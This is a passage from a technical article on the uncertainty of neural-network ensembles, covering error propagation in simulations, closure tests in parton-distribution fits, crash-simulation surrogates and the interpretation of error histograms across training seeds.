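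For averages over a simulation at a fixed temperature, Kellner and Ceriotti give a cheaper approximation. They run one simulation with the members' average energy V̄ and estimate what member m would have given for a property A:

⟨A⟩ₘ ≈ ⟨A⟩ − β Cov(A, Vₘ − V̄)

All the quantities on the right come from the single simulation, and β is one divided by the temperature in energy units. If member m assigns extra energy to arrangements of atoms where A is large, those arrangements would be rarer in its own simulation, and its average of A would be lower. The approximation can't account for arrangements that the single simulation never reached, so it is least reliable when a member's own simulation would have reached very different ones.

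### When predictions become inputs

When a network reuses its own predictions, as the reactor networks must in a long simulation, there are several ways to carry the spread forward, and they give very different answers. Suppose the members predict changes per step that are constant over time and have a standard deviation of 1 between members:

| Treatment at each step | Spread after ten steps | Assumption |
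|---|---|---|
| Each trajectory keeps its own member | 10 | One unknown rule governs every step |
| Each trajectory draws a new member | 3.2 | Errors at different steps are independent |
| All members start from the average prediction | 1 | Earlier predictions were exact |

Feedback can also multiply errors. If three members multiply the current value by 0.98, 1.00 and 1.02 at each step, their results differ by only a few percent at first. After 50 steps, a starting value of 1 has become 0.36, 1.00 and 2.69 respectively. If each trajectory draws a new member at every step, the differences mostly cancel, and the final value is typically within about 12% of where it started.

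The distinction between keeping a member and redrawing it comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) trained five networks on bootstrap resamples and simulated 20 trajectories for each plan. Their TS∞ method uses the same network throughout a trajectory, while TS1 redraws one of the five at each step.

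TS∞ fits the usual meaning of epistemic uncertainty, since the laws governing a robot arm, for example, are fixed but not known exactly. TS1 instead limits how far trajectories can drift apart because of persistent differences between networks. Both versions draw outcome noise afresh at each step from the networks' variance outputs. TS∞ also lets a user separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty as in the total-variance formula, using whole trajectories instead of single predictions.

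In tests on four simulated control tasks, Chua and colleagues found that the propagation method affected performance only slightly, and less than the choice of network did. This is weak evidence about error bars, because they measured rewards and their controller replanned after every action, which left less time for errors to build up. They also tried propagating only the average prediction, and warn that small biases can then compound quickly, with no indication of how bad the forecast has become.

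Keeping one member throughout a long forecast is therefore the better default. In the reactor study, this would also require matching the networks in pairs, because the temperature networks seem to take the previous viscosity as an input, and the viscosity networks the previous temperature. Each temperature network should run alongside the viscosity network trained on the same simulated trajectory. Random pairs would break the relationship between the two outputs. The joint draws in step 2 of the metrology guide prevent the same mistake.

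### When some members fail

Feedback can also make a calculation break down. Large eddy simulation, for example, computes a turbulent flow on a coarse grid and uses a closure model to supply the effect of eddies too small for the grid. If the closure model is a network, its output changes the flow, and the changed flow becomes its next input.

Van Gastelen, Edeling and Sanderse (2025), in *Energy-Conserving Neural Network Closure Model for Long-Time Accurate and Stable LES*, trained five copies of each of three kinds of network, checked that training had converged for all of them, and then ran each copy in a simulation of decaying turbulence. Two of the five ordinary convolutional networks made the simulation unstable, as did three of the five networks of a second kind, which conserved momentum. None of the five networks with the researchers' own architecture did. The networks that kept the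 simulation stable had similar errors.

Five successes alone would prove little, since an architecture that failed 45% of the time would still produce five in a row about once in twenty attempts. The stronger evidence is mathematical. For a flow u, the new architecture has the form

c(u) = (K − Kᵀ)u − QᵀQu

where the network's outputs determine the matrices K and Q. The energy that the closure adds is uᵀc(u). The K terms cancel in this product, leaving −‖Qu‖², which is never positive. Whatever weights training produces, the closure cannot feed energy into the flow. The price is that it removes somewhat too much energy, and it can't represent the energy that small eddies sometimes return to large ones.

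An earlier study of simpler, one-dimensional equations shows how a comparison can leave out failures. In *Energy-Conserving Neural Network for Turbulence Closure Modeling*, Van Gastelen, Edeling and Sanderse (2023) trained ten networks of each kind, differing only in their seeds, and ran 20 simulations with each network. In one test case, two convolutional networks failed in all 20 simulations, and they left these networks off the graph of errors and said so in the caption. In another part of the study, they averaged the errors over only the stable simulations, which can make an architecture that fails often look better than it is.

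A reasonable argument for dropping failed members is that a real flow doesn't acquire infinite energy, so a network that predicts this is certainly wrong. A Bayesian who took that fact into account would give the network no weight. However, the remaining members may have the same fault to a lesser degree. In the 2025 study, one convolutional network on a finer grid reached the end of its simulation, but numerical noise was already building up in the flow. That network might also have failed in a longer simulation.

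Dropping members is easiest to defend when the rule is fixed in advance and a user could apply the same rule before relying on a network. The ensemble then represents networks that were trained and passed that check. Removing a member because its final answer looks extreme is harder to justify, since it narrows the spread the ensemble is meant to measure. An estimate of how likely a newly trained network is to work has to include the failures. In every case, a report should give the number of failures and any rule used to exclude them.

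The summary can often include the failures. OIML points out that a coverage interval can exist even when the mean and standard deviation do not. If a failure counts as an infinitely high energy, two failures among 100 members leave the 95% interval finite, because the interval ends at the 98th-lowest value. A third failure makes its upper end infinite. Two failures among the five convolutional networks in the 2025 study would leave the median finite, but three out of five, as for the momentum-conserving networks, would make it infinite.

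### Separating differences between runs from sampling noise

Some later calculations are random themselves. Even a single trained network then gives a slightly different answer each time, and the spread of the final results mixes this sampling noise with differences between the networks. Let S² be the observed variance between the members' results, σ² the variance of single samples from one member, and n the number of samples per member. The variance due to the members alone is approximately

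S² − σ²/n

In *Testing machine-learned distributions against Monte Carlo data*, Kaiser, Karsch and colleagues (2026) made n large enough that the correction hardly mattered. They work on lattice QCD, which simulates the strong nuclear force on a grid of points in space and time. The simulations take a lot of computing time, so the group trained networks to generate random values of two measured quantities at settings that nobody had simulated. One of these quantities, the chiral condensate, indicates which phase the quarks are in.

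For one trained network and one grid size, the mean condensate was 0.981 and the standard deviation of single samples was 0.152. With a million samples, the standard error of the mean is 0.152/√1,000,000 ≈ 0.00015, or about 0.02%. Kaiser and colleagues retrained the network with different seeds and used the standard deviation between runs as their main uncertainty because it was much larger than the sampling error.

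With fewer samples, differences between the networks would have been hard to tell apart from sampling noise. If the networks' true means differed with a standard deviation of 0.005, the observed spread with 100 samples each would be about 0.016, nearly all of it sampling noise. With a million samples each, it would be 0.005. Drawing more samples from one network makes its average more precise but gives no information about how another training run would have differed.

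Kaiser and colleagues call the sampling error statistical and the variation between runs systematic, whereas Haußmann and colleagues call the variation between runs statistical. These labels matter less than the source of the variation. All the runs in the lattice study used the same simulation data, so their spread measures only procedural variability.

The researchers also carried the spread through a long calculation to find the critical quark mass, at which an abrupt change of phase becomes gradual. For each seed, they computed the skewness (asymmetry) and kurtosis (heaviness of the tails) of the generated values, then fitted a formula to the kurtosis at several masses and grid sizes. The fit gave no useful uncertainty for any one seed, but the scatter of the critical masses across seeds showed how much the answer depended on training.

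The scatter was wider when the researchers left out all the data for the middle grid size, as it should be. But with all the data included, most seeds gave a critical mass below the value from direct simulation. Near an abrupt transition, the true distribution has two peaks, and the networks put too much probability between them. This repeatedly raised the kurtosis and lowered the fitted mass. A more complex network reduced the bias. In a test that required extrapolation, the networks gave a critical mass of 0.0230 ± 0.0009, while direct simulation gave 0.0261 ± 0.0003, a difference of 3.3 standard deviations.

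### Small errors inside a simulation

A network that performs well on test data can still distort a simulation that calls it millions of times. *Uncertainty in AI-driven Monte Carlo simulations* (Tzivrailis, Rosso and Kawasaki, 2026) shows this with a standard model of a magnet, a 48 × 48 grid with a number at each site. The simulations use the Metropolis algorithm, on which the reactor study's random walk was also based. Here the algorithm accepts a change δ to one site with probability min(1, e^(−ΔS)), where ΔS is the change it causes in a quantity similar to energy. The researchers trained networks to predict the slope needed to calculate ΔS. The predictions were accurate on test configurations, but simulations that used a single network produced the wrong distributions of energy and magnetisation. Near the point where the model becomes magnetic, these simulations tended to settle in the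 non-magnetic phase.

Part of the reason is the same as in the squaring example. If the estimate of ΔS has a random Gaussian error with mean zero and variance v, the average of e^(−ΔS) is too large by a factor of e^(v/2), even though the average of ΔS is correct. Adding v/2 to the estimate cancels this factor. Tzivrailis and colleagues averaged the predictions of N = 3 networks and added a penalty:

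estimated ΔS + σ²δ²/(2N)

Here σ² is the variance between the networks' predicted slopes. The simulation therefore rejects slightly more changes where the networks disagree. Averaging alone corrected part of the distortion, and the penalty corrected most of the rest. The penalty lowered the acceptance rate by only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points.

The theory behind the penalty assumes a fresh random error at every step, as if a member were redrawn each time. But the same three networks are kept throughout, so they make the same error whenever the simulation returns to the same configuration. The case for the penalty therefore rests mainly on results from simulations that began from typical configurations. Simulations that began from untypical ones failed with or without the penalty.

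Using the spread in this way produces one corrected simulation rather than a range of possible results. Running a separate simulation with each network would show how much the result depends on the training run, but each simulation would still have its own distortion.

Increasing the number of networks from three to eight left the remaining errors about the same, which Tzivrailis and colleagues attribute to bias common to all the networks. To examine this bias, they trained 800 networks and compared their errors at two sites of one configuration. The errors were centred close to zero at the site where the true slope had a typical value of 0.6, but the networks were clearly biased at the site where it had a rare value of 8.2.

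## Comparing an ensemble with a reference model

Tzivrailis and colleagues could measure the bias in their 800 networks because they knew the true slope at both sites. Users of an ensemble rarely know the right answer, but many have a reference model they trust, such as a simulation. The ensemble may agree with the reference model's central prediction or with its whole uncertainty distribution, but neither kind of agreement guarantees that the ensemble predicts real outcomes.

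An ensemble and a reference model are easiest to match, and to compare, on their central predictions. The comparison of image classifiers with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, for instance, covered only averaged predictions. An ensemble whose members differ only in their random seeds, trained on noise-free simulations, can closely match the simulation's central prediction and still have the wrong spread.

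Any agreement with a reference passes on the reference's own errors:

ensemble − reality = (ensemble − reference) + (reference − reality)

If the reactor equations underpredict a real tank's temperature by 3 degrees, an ensemble that matches the equations to within 0.1 degrees will also underpredict it by about 3 degrees.

A network can also agree well with the reference model on average but fail in the tails. Wade and Teferra (2026), in *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation*, trained single networks to imitate a standard numerical solution of a heat-conduction problem with a random heat source. The worst errors were about ten times the average error. In one test case the true peak temperature was 783 K, about 17 K above the training maximum, but the network predicted a peak only 5.7 K above that maximum. An estimate of how often the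 material overheats would therefore be too low if it relied on this network. They also found that retraining from different starting weights hardly affected accuracy, so the spread of a seed-only ensemble would probably not have revealed the problem.

### Why overlapping bands prove little

Costa and colleagues judged their reactor networks by whether the uncertainty bands of the networks and the equations overlapped. To see how weak this criterion is, take two independent estimates, a and b, with standard errors s_a and s_b. Their 95% intervals touch or overlap when

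|a − b| ≤ 1.96 (s_a + s_b)

A standard test for a difference uses a stricter limit:

|a − b| ≤ 1.96 √(s_a² + s_b²)

If both standard errors equal s, the 95% intervals still touch when the estimates are 3.92s apart, although the difference is already significant at the 5% level in the standard test once it exceeds 2.77s. If the true values were equal, a difference of at least 3.92s would occur only about six times in a thousand (p ≈ 0.006).

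The estimates in the reactor study were not independent either, because the networks were trained on the equations' output. A positive correlation makes the difference between two estimates less variable. With a correlation of 0.9 and equal standard errors s, a difference of 0.88s would be significant, which is less than a quarter of the largest difference at which the two intervals still overlap.

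Wide bands also pass more easily. The standard test shares this fault to a lesser degree, because large standard errors make differences harder to detect, and failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none. To demonstrate agreement, one has to choose a tolerance beforehand and show that the discrepancy is smaller than that tolerance.

Both formulas apply to two estimates of a single number. When an ensemble is meant to reproduce a reference's uncertainty, the two bands should coincide, not just overlap.

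### Endpoints, coverage and whole distributions

The metrology guide JCGM 101, whose six-step Monte Carlo procedure appeared in connection with propagating the spread, has a test of this kind in its clause 8. Metrologists use it to check a simpler calculation against a Monte Carlo one. Applied to an ensemble with a 95% interval from E_low to E_high and a reference with an interval from R_low to R_high, it requires both

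|E_low − R_low| ≤ δ and |E_high − R_high| ≤ δ

The tolerance δ is half a unit in the last digit that the user considers meaningful in the standard uncertainty. For a standard uncertainty of 4 degrees, δ is 0.5 degrees with one meaningful digit and 0.05 degrees with two (4.0). A tolerance of 0.05 degrees is very strict for a neural network, and an engineer might reasonably base δ instead on how large an error would change a decision.

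Two intervals can have the same endpoints and different shapes in between. A fuller comparison uses the cumulative distributions. Let F(x) be the share of the ensemble's predictions that are at or below x, and G(x) the same share for the reference. Two common distances are

D = max |F(x) − G(x)| and W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

D, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distribution curves. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the area between them and has the same units as the prediction. For two samples of equal size, W is the average absolute difference between values of the same rank. For example, samples of 9, 10, 11 and 8, 10, 12 give (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. The distance is more useful here than a p-value because, with 10,000 independent draws from each distribution, a D of only 0.02 would be statistically significant even if the difference were too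 small to matter in practice.

Often only single outcomes are available, such as one measurement or one new simulation for each input. Coverage is then easy to calculate, but an ensemble can achieve high coverage simply by having very wide intervals. A proper score avoids this, because its long-run average is best when the predicted distribution is the true one. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is a proper score that suits ensembles. For members x₁, …, x_M and an outcome y,

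CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xₘ − y| − (1/2M²) Σₘ Σₙ |xₘ − xₙ|

Lower scores are better. The first term is the members' average distance from the outcome, and the second lowers the score as the members spread out. If the outcome is 12, members at 9, 10 and 11 score 1.56. Members at 8, 10 and 12 score 1.11, because they are more spread out but have the same average distance from the outcome. Members at 0, 10 and 20 are spread too widely and score 2.89.

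The criteria can give quite different verdicts. Suppose the reference distribution is a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 4, real outcomes follow it, and four large ensembles also have bell-shaped distributions:

| Ensemble | Overlaps reference interval | Endpoint difference | Outcomes inside 95% interval | W | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as reference | Yes | 0 | 95% | 0 | 2.26 |
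| Half as wide | Yes | 3.9 | 67% | 1.6 | 2.44 |
| Three times as wide | Yes | 15.7 | 100% | 6.4 | 3.32 |
| Same width, 6 too high | Yes | 6.0 | 68% | 6.0 | 4.58 |

All four ensembles pass the overlap criterion. Coverage is too low for both the narrow ensemble and the shifted one, so it doesn't show which of the two problems an ensemble has. Someone who assumed that more coverage is always better would choose the ensemble that is three times too wide. The correct ensemble has the best average CRPS, but halving its width worsens the score by only 8%, so detecting an overconfident ensemble this way can take many outcomes.

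### Closure tests

A reference simulation has errors, and real measurements contain noise. A closure test avoids both problems by using a truth chosen in advance. Physicists in the NNPDF collaboration use such tests to check their proton fits. They choose a set of parton distributions as the truth, calculate what each experiment would have measured, add noise and run their complete fitting procedure on the resulting data. They then check whether the truth falls inside the stated uncertainty. They repeat the test with fresh noise because the result from a single artificial dataset could be due to chance.

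Forte and Carrazza (2020), in *Parton distribution functions*, describe three levels of artificial data. Let f be the true values, η a draw of noise with the size and correlations of real measurement errors, and ε⁽ᵏ⁾ a further draw for network k. The networks are then fitted to

- level 0: f
- level 1: f + η
- level 2: f + η + ε⁽ᵏ⁾

Level 0 tests whether the networks are flexible enough and the training good enough to reproduce perfect data. Even when they succeed, the networks disagree somewhat, because different parton distributions can give the same measurements. At level 1, all the networks fit the same noisy data, as in a seed-only ensemble. At level 2, each network fits data with its own noise, which is how the collaboration applies the replica method to real data. Where data constrained the gluon distribution, the uncertainty at level 0 and the increases at levels 1 and 2 were roughly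 equal, so a level 1 ensemble would have missed a substantial part of the uncertainty.

To judge the size of the uncertainty, the collaboration compares each ensemble's actual error with its spread. For one measurement with error σ, let g_k be the prediction of network k, ḡ the average prediction of the K networks, and

bias = (ḡ − f)²/σ² and variance = (1/K) Σ (g_k − ḡ)²/σ²

The full versions average over many measurements and allow for correlated errors. The bias-to-variance ratio is

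R = √(average bias / average variance)

where the averages run over the repeated artificial datasets. "Bias" has an unusual meaning here. It is the squared error of one ensemble's average, including the error that comes from the noise in its dataset, so it should not be zero. It should equal the variance, which makes R equal to 1. In the earlier example of 25 measurements of a constant, the average is typically wrong by 0.2 and the replicas have a standard deviation of 0.2, so R is 1. The seed-only ensemble in that example has no spread at all, and its R is infinite.

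In *The Path to Proton Structure at One-Percent Accuracy*, Ball, Carrazza and colleagues (2021) tested NNPDF4.0, the collaboration's fourth-generation fit, on 25 artificial datasets, with 40 networks for each. They used one randomly chosen network from their fit to real data as the truth, because a single network has more structure than the average of many. They evaluated the predictions on measurements that the fits had not used. R was 1.03 ± 0.05, and the one-standard-deviation band contained the truth 68% of the time, as expected for Gaussian errors.

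The totals conceal some differences between types of measurement. For jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision, R was 1.14 ± 0.05 and coverage was 63%, so the uncertainties were somewhat too small. For the production of single photons, R was 0.71 ± 0.06 and coverage was 81%, so they were too large. These deviations from 1 are about three and five times the quoted errors, which makes chance an unlikely explanation unless the quoted errors are too small. For Gaussian errors, the coverage of the one-standard-deviation band should be

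erf(1/(R√2))

where erf is the error function. Ball and colleagues print this formula with R in the numerator, which would make coverage rise as the uncertainties became too small. Their tabulated values follow the correct version.

An earlier closure test, of the previous generation of the method, found a coverage of 69.9% against an expected 68.3%. To save computing time, the test used the uncertainty from a single ensemble. But it used another group's parton distributions as the truth, so the result did not depend on a truth produced by NNPDF's own networks.

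A closure test measures only how often the truth falls inside the ensemble's band, so an ensemble can pass without matching a Bayesian posterior. For many users, this coverage matters more than agreement with the posterior.

Costa and colleagues could have run a closure test on their reactor, because they knew the true parameter values. Repeating the whole procedure 25 times with fresh measurement noise would have taken about eight months, or less if they had split the work across several computers.

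### Faulty data and later measurements

The NNPDF4.0 closure test assumes that the physicists know the size of the measurement errors and the relevant laws exactly. In *Evaluating the faithfulness of PDF uncertainties in the presence of inconsistent data*, Barontini, Costantini and colleagues (2025) dropped the first assumption. Many data points can share a measurement error, as when a badly calibrated detector shifts all its readings together. The researchers generated data with the full errors but understated these shared errors when they fitted part of the data.

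They used 25 artificial datasets with 100 networks each and measured a normalised bias, which is the typical error divided by the stated uncertainty. It resembles R but gives less weight to chance fluctuations in small datasets. The table shows the normalised bias followed by the coverage of the one-standard-deviation band:

| Data with understated errors | Common errors stated correctly | Stated at 33–40% of true size | Left out |
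|---|---|---|---|
| HERA collider data (860 of 2,576 fitted points) | 0.9, 72% | 1.1, 64% | 1.6, 52% |
| One dataset on pairs of leptons (48 of 3,772) | 0.9, 74% | 1.0, 69% | 1.2, 63% |
| One dataset on jets (171 of 3,793) | 0.9, 75% | 1.0, 70% | 2.5, 45% |

Moderate faults affected the fits surprisingly little. The overall uncertainties stayed nearly right even when the stated common errors were less than half their true size. Leaving the common errors out altogether did far more damage, especially for the jet data, which largely determine the gluon distribution at medium momentum.

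If every uncertainty in the jet case had been too small by a factor of 2.5, coverage would have fallen to 31%. The observed coverage was 45%, which suggests that the underestimation was concentrated in some predictions, and the results for individual datasets confirm this. The error in one prediction for top quarks was 5.9 times the stated uncertainty, while several predictions unrelated to the gluon were unaffected.

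In the HERA case, the main effect was a smaller ensemble spread. In the lepton and jet cases, the average prediction moved away from the truth while the spread stayed about the same, so the spread did not indicate the shift.

With real data the truth is unknown, so Barontini and colleagues also looked for a way to detect faulty datasets. They refit everything with the suspect dataset given as much weight as all the others combined. If the suspect dataset still fits badly, or if the fit to another dataset gets much worse, they flag the suspect dataset. They tested this method on only one faulty dataset and one sound one. With a suitable threshold, it correctly classified about 90% of cases for each. They recommend setting a new threshold for each application.

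Ball and colleagues tested their predictions against real outcomes by fitting networks only to older measurements and predicting newer ones, which they call a future test. They measured the misfit by χ² per data point, the average squared difference between prediction and measurement in units of the expected error, which should be close to 1. Networks fitted to data from before the HERA collider had a χ² of 19.5 on the later measurements when the expected error included only measurement error, and 1.16 when it also included the ensemble's uncertainty. The predictions were often far off, but by about as much as the combined uncertainty implied. For networks fitted to all data from before the Large Hadron Collider, χ² was 2.10 without the ensemble's uncertainty and 1.15 with it.

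This is stronger evidence than a closure test because it includes any errors in the theory and the experiments. It is not a true forecast, because the researchers already had the newer data when they developed the method.

### Ten networks and a bumper beam

Recent engineering comparisons show how poorly an ensemble's raw spread can match its errors. The ten networks in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* learned from 85 simulations of the bumper beam hitting a barrier, with different thicknesses for its two parts. Five further simulations served as the test. The study compared the ensemble with a single network that used dropout, which stayed switched on during prediction so that 50 repeated predictions differed. Both methods used two-standard-deviation bands, and the test quantity was the displacement of one point on the front of the beam at 101 time steps:

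| | Ten-member ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | 2.89% | 4.50% |
| Time steps inside the band | 42.2% | 100% |
| Lowest and highest coverage in a run | 5% and 67% | 100% and 100% |
| Average width of the band | 7.65 mm | 13.75 mm |

The ensemble predicted better than the reference model, but its uncertainty bands were far too narrow. In two of the five tests, nine of its networks made almost identical wrong predictions. The bands in those tests were only 2.4 and 3.7 mm wide, and the simulated displacement was outside them at about 95% of the time steps.

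In the other three tests, the bands were 10 to 11 mm wide and coverage was about two-thirds, because one network had trained badly. Its test error was 6.69%, against about 2.5% for each of the others. If nine members agree exactly and the tenth differs by d, the standard deviation is 0.3d and the full band is 1.2d wide, so a single network 9 mm away from the rest is enough to produce an 11 mm band. Without the failed run, average coverage would probably have been even lower than 42%. The better coverage in these three tests can hardly be credited to the method, since it depended on one of the ten training runs failing.

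The thickness listed for one part of the beam in these three tests also exceeds the stated limit of 2.6 mm. Either the networks had to extrapolate, which could explain why the failed network diverged so much, or the study contains a misprint.

The study describes the dropout bands as conservative and well calibrated. They were safer, but a correct 95% band should contain about 95% of outcomes, so coverage of 100% could mean that the bands were too wide. The study reports no proper score, which would have accounted for both the ensemble's accuracy and its overconfidence.

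Dropout had perfect coverage for the bumper beam but did much worse in a later test on a whole vehicle. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, trained networks on 135 crash simulations that varied the thickness of 33 components. At 185 points near the driver and passenger, the 95% dropout bands contained only 46.4% of the simulated displacements. The vehicle's rebound dominated two of the seven held-out crashes. Errors in those two were 1.77 times as large as in the other five, yet the predicted uncertainty was slightly smaller. The researchers did not train an ensemble on these data.

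### Why time steps are not independent tests

Five tests with 101 time steps each provide less information on coverage than 505 independent predictions. A prediction that is 3 mm too low at one step is probably about 3 mm too low at the next, so hits and misses come in long stretches. If the correlation between neighbouring steps is 0.95 and falls steadily as steps get further apart, the 101 steps in a test provide about as much information as three independent steps.

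Forte and Carrazza make the same point about parton distributions. The values at neighbouring momentum fractions are highly correlated, so counting how many points of one curve lie inside the band does not give a confidence level. That requires repeating the whole fit with new data and counting how often the true value at a given point lies inside the band.

For the bumper beam, the safest approach is to treat each simulation as one test. The dropout band then passed all five tests. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because five successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty if only 55% of new designs stayed inside their bands throughout the crash.

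The evidence against the ensemble is much stronger, even with only five tests. If its bands contained 95% of time steps on average over all designs, they could miss a third or more of the time steps in at most 15% of designs, because otherwise the average miss rate would exceed 5%. They missed about a third or more in all five test designs. If the test designs were chosen at random, bands with 95% coverage would do this with probability below one in ten thousand, however strongly the time steps within each simulation depend on each other.

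The same caution applies to the reactor study, which has only 30 settings of the input flows. A comparison along one trajectory is therefore closer to 30 tests than to thousands.

Points in space, like points in time, are not independent. Tangsali and colleagues also trained a five-member ensemble to predict the pressure and friction of air on the surface of a car. The standard deviation of the drag was 15 to 22 times as large when they calculated the drag separately from each member's complete prediction as when they treated the surface points as independent. They therefore resampled whole cars instead of individual points to estimate how much their results depended on the choice of test cars.

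### Correcting the width with held-out cases

The car study shows how much of an ensemble's overconfidence a simple correction can remove. Tangsali and colleagues trained all the networks on simulations of fastbacks, cars with a sloping rear. They compared the ensemble against dropout and a Gaussian-process layer, which adds a learned estimate of the remaining error. Much as Kellner and Ceriotti did, they used 100 further fastbacks to find the factor by which each method's standard deviations were too small. They tested the corrected bands on another 100.

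Besides coverage, they reported the negative log predictive density, a proper score with the same form as the deep-ensemble training loss plus a constant. Lower is better:

| Method | 95% coverage, raw | 95% coverage, corrected | Score, raw | Score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-member ensemble | 68.1% | 95.4% | 4.41 | 1.32 |
| Dropout | 51.1% | 94.8% | 8.54 | 1.24 |
| Gaussian process | 90.0% | 94.9% | 0.97 | 0.91 |

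The ensemble's standard deviations had to grow by factors of 2.6 to 3.4. Having only five members also lowers coverage, but by far too little to explain factors this large. The simulations were deterministic, so the missing uncertainty was not noise in the outcomes either. Most of it must have been error that the members shared.

After the correction, the three methods had similar coverage, but the Gaussian process still had the best score. Two sets of bands can contain the same share of outcomes even if only one is wide in the right places.

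A correction factor is reliable only for cases like those used to calculate it. On estate cars, which have a much blunter rear, the ensemble's corrected coverage remained good at 94.7%. But its pressure errors were 35% larger than on fastbacks, while its spread in pressure was only 11% larger. A fixed factor can't correct this mismatch, because it multiplies the spread equally for both kinds of car.

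## What histograms of error across runs show

The scores in the car study compare an ensemble's predictions with individual outcomes. Many researchers also plot a histogram of errors, with one value per training run, as Costa and colleagues did for their reactor networks. This histogram shows how reliably a training recipe produces an accurate network, but not how uncertain any prediction is.

### One number for each run

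Suppose M networks make predictions for the same n test cases. Their absolute errors form a table with one row per network and one column per case, and the average of each row is that network's mean absolute error (MAE).

The histogram across runs shows the M row averages. The n errors in a row show how one network's accuracy varies between cases, and the M predictions behind a column give the ensemble's spread for one case. Averaging each row loses the information about the columns, so the histogram doesn't show the spread for individual cases.

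For example, two ensembles of four networks each predict two quantities whose true values are 10 and 20:

| Network | Predictions in ensemble A | Predictions in ensemble B | MAE in both | Mean squared error in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11, 21 | 11, 19 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 11, 21 | 9, 21 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 12, 22 | 12, 18 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 12, 22 | 8, 22 | 2 | 4 |

A and B have identical error histograms, but the spread for each quantity is 0.58 in A and 1.83 in B. The networks in A all err in the same direction, so their average is 1.5 too high, while the average of B is exactly right.

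Language models from different training runs can have similar accuracy but give different answers, as Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers did. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten training runs for each of five sizes of language model. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement between the runs' individual answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 for identical answers, 0 for chance-level agreement), was only about 0.5 at the end of training. Kappa had been about 0.7 near step 1,000 of 143,000, before most of the improvement in accuracy.

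### Reading the shape

A narrow single peak means the recipe works about equally well with any seed. For example, in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small image classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 10,000 different seeds, for 30 seconds each. The accuracies ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points. Picard points out that many researchers would publish an improvement as large as the gap between the worst and best seeds.

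The gap of 1.82 points between the best and worst runs is about what a normal distribution would produce. The highest and lowest of 10,000 draws would typically lie 7.7 standard deviations apart, or 1.77 points here. The same holds for Picard's smaller experiments. The range was 1.27 points in 500 longer runs (1.21 expected) and 0.44 points in 50 runs of a network pretrained on ImageNet (0.45 expected). The extremes therefore depend heavily on the number of runs, so comparing the best results of two studies is unfair if one tried more seeds.

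A long right tail means that most runs succeeded and a few did much worse. To find such runs, van der Wal and colleagues looked for accuracies more than two standard deviations from the mean for that model size. They found two among the 50 runs, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. This rule would not work with five runs, because a failed run increases the standard deviation it is measured against. Among M runs, none can be more than (M − 1)/√M standard deviations from the mean, which is 2.85 for ten runs but only 1.79 for five.

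Two peaks suggest that training has two distinct outcomes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) randomised the last layers of a language model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of networks scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format, while the other scored 25% or more, at least as good as guessing. The two peaks remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous loss. A dip test, which measures how far the data are from the closest single-peaked distribution, gave p < 0.001.

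When a histogram of error across runs has separate peaks, its mean may fall between them, where there are few runs or none. Reporting the share of successful runs and their average error separately is more informative. In a related experiment with small networks that learned to add long numbers, the most common accuracy jumped as the networks grew, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. Someone who trained only one network of each size could have mistaken a gradual rise in the chance of success for a sudden new ability.

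If the test histogram shows generally larger errors than the validation histogram, the test cases may be harder, or the researcher may have tuned the settings to suit the validation data. If the test errors are smaller, as in the reactor study, the test cases are probably easier. Such a gap usually affects every run, so training more networks will not remove it. The two histograms don't show whether the same runs did well on both sets, but a plot of each run's test error against its validation error does.

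### Choosing the error, the summary and the bins

MAE and mean squared error (MSE) can rank networks differently because MSE also depends on how unevenly the errors are distributed. For any one network,

MSE = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors

Errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give an MAE of 2 and an MSE of 4. Errors of 0, 0, 0 and 6 give a lower MAE of 1.5 but a higher MSE of 9.

Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, trained a network to imitate a simulation of severe reactor accidents. For predictions one hour ahead, its mean absolute error was 11% higher than that of the best earlier networks, but its root-mean-square error was 29% lower, probably because it made fewer large errors. But each figure comes from a single run, so the ranking could change with another seed.

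Squaring also stretches the right tail of a histogram. The worst viscosity network in the reactor study had 13 times the median MAE but 310 times the median MSE. Quantiles are less sensitive to the choice of error measure. If three networks have root-mean-square errors of 1, 2 and 3, their MSEs are 1, 4 and 9. The median MSE, 4, is the square of the median root-mean-square error, but the mean MSE, 4.67, is not the square of the mean root-mean-square error, 2. The median, a few other quantiles and the number of failures therefore summarize a skewed histogram well. The mean is still useful to someone who will train only one network, because it estimates that network's expected error, including the risk of failure.

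The choice of bins can create or hide peaks. Errors of 2.7, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.3 look flat in bins from 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, but form one peak in a bin from 2.5 to 3.5. Histograms of accuracy can also show false peaks because accuracy takes only certain values. With 1,000 test questions, these values are 0.1 percentage points apart, so bins 0.15 points wide alternate between containing two possible values and one. A common rule sets the bin width at twice the interquartile range divided by the cube root of the number of runs. For 20 runs with normally distributed errors, this gives bins about one standard deviation wide, too coarse to reveal much about shape. With so few runs, plotting each one as a separate mark is better, as Picard did beneath the histograms.

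### Real differences and test-set noise

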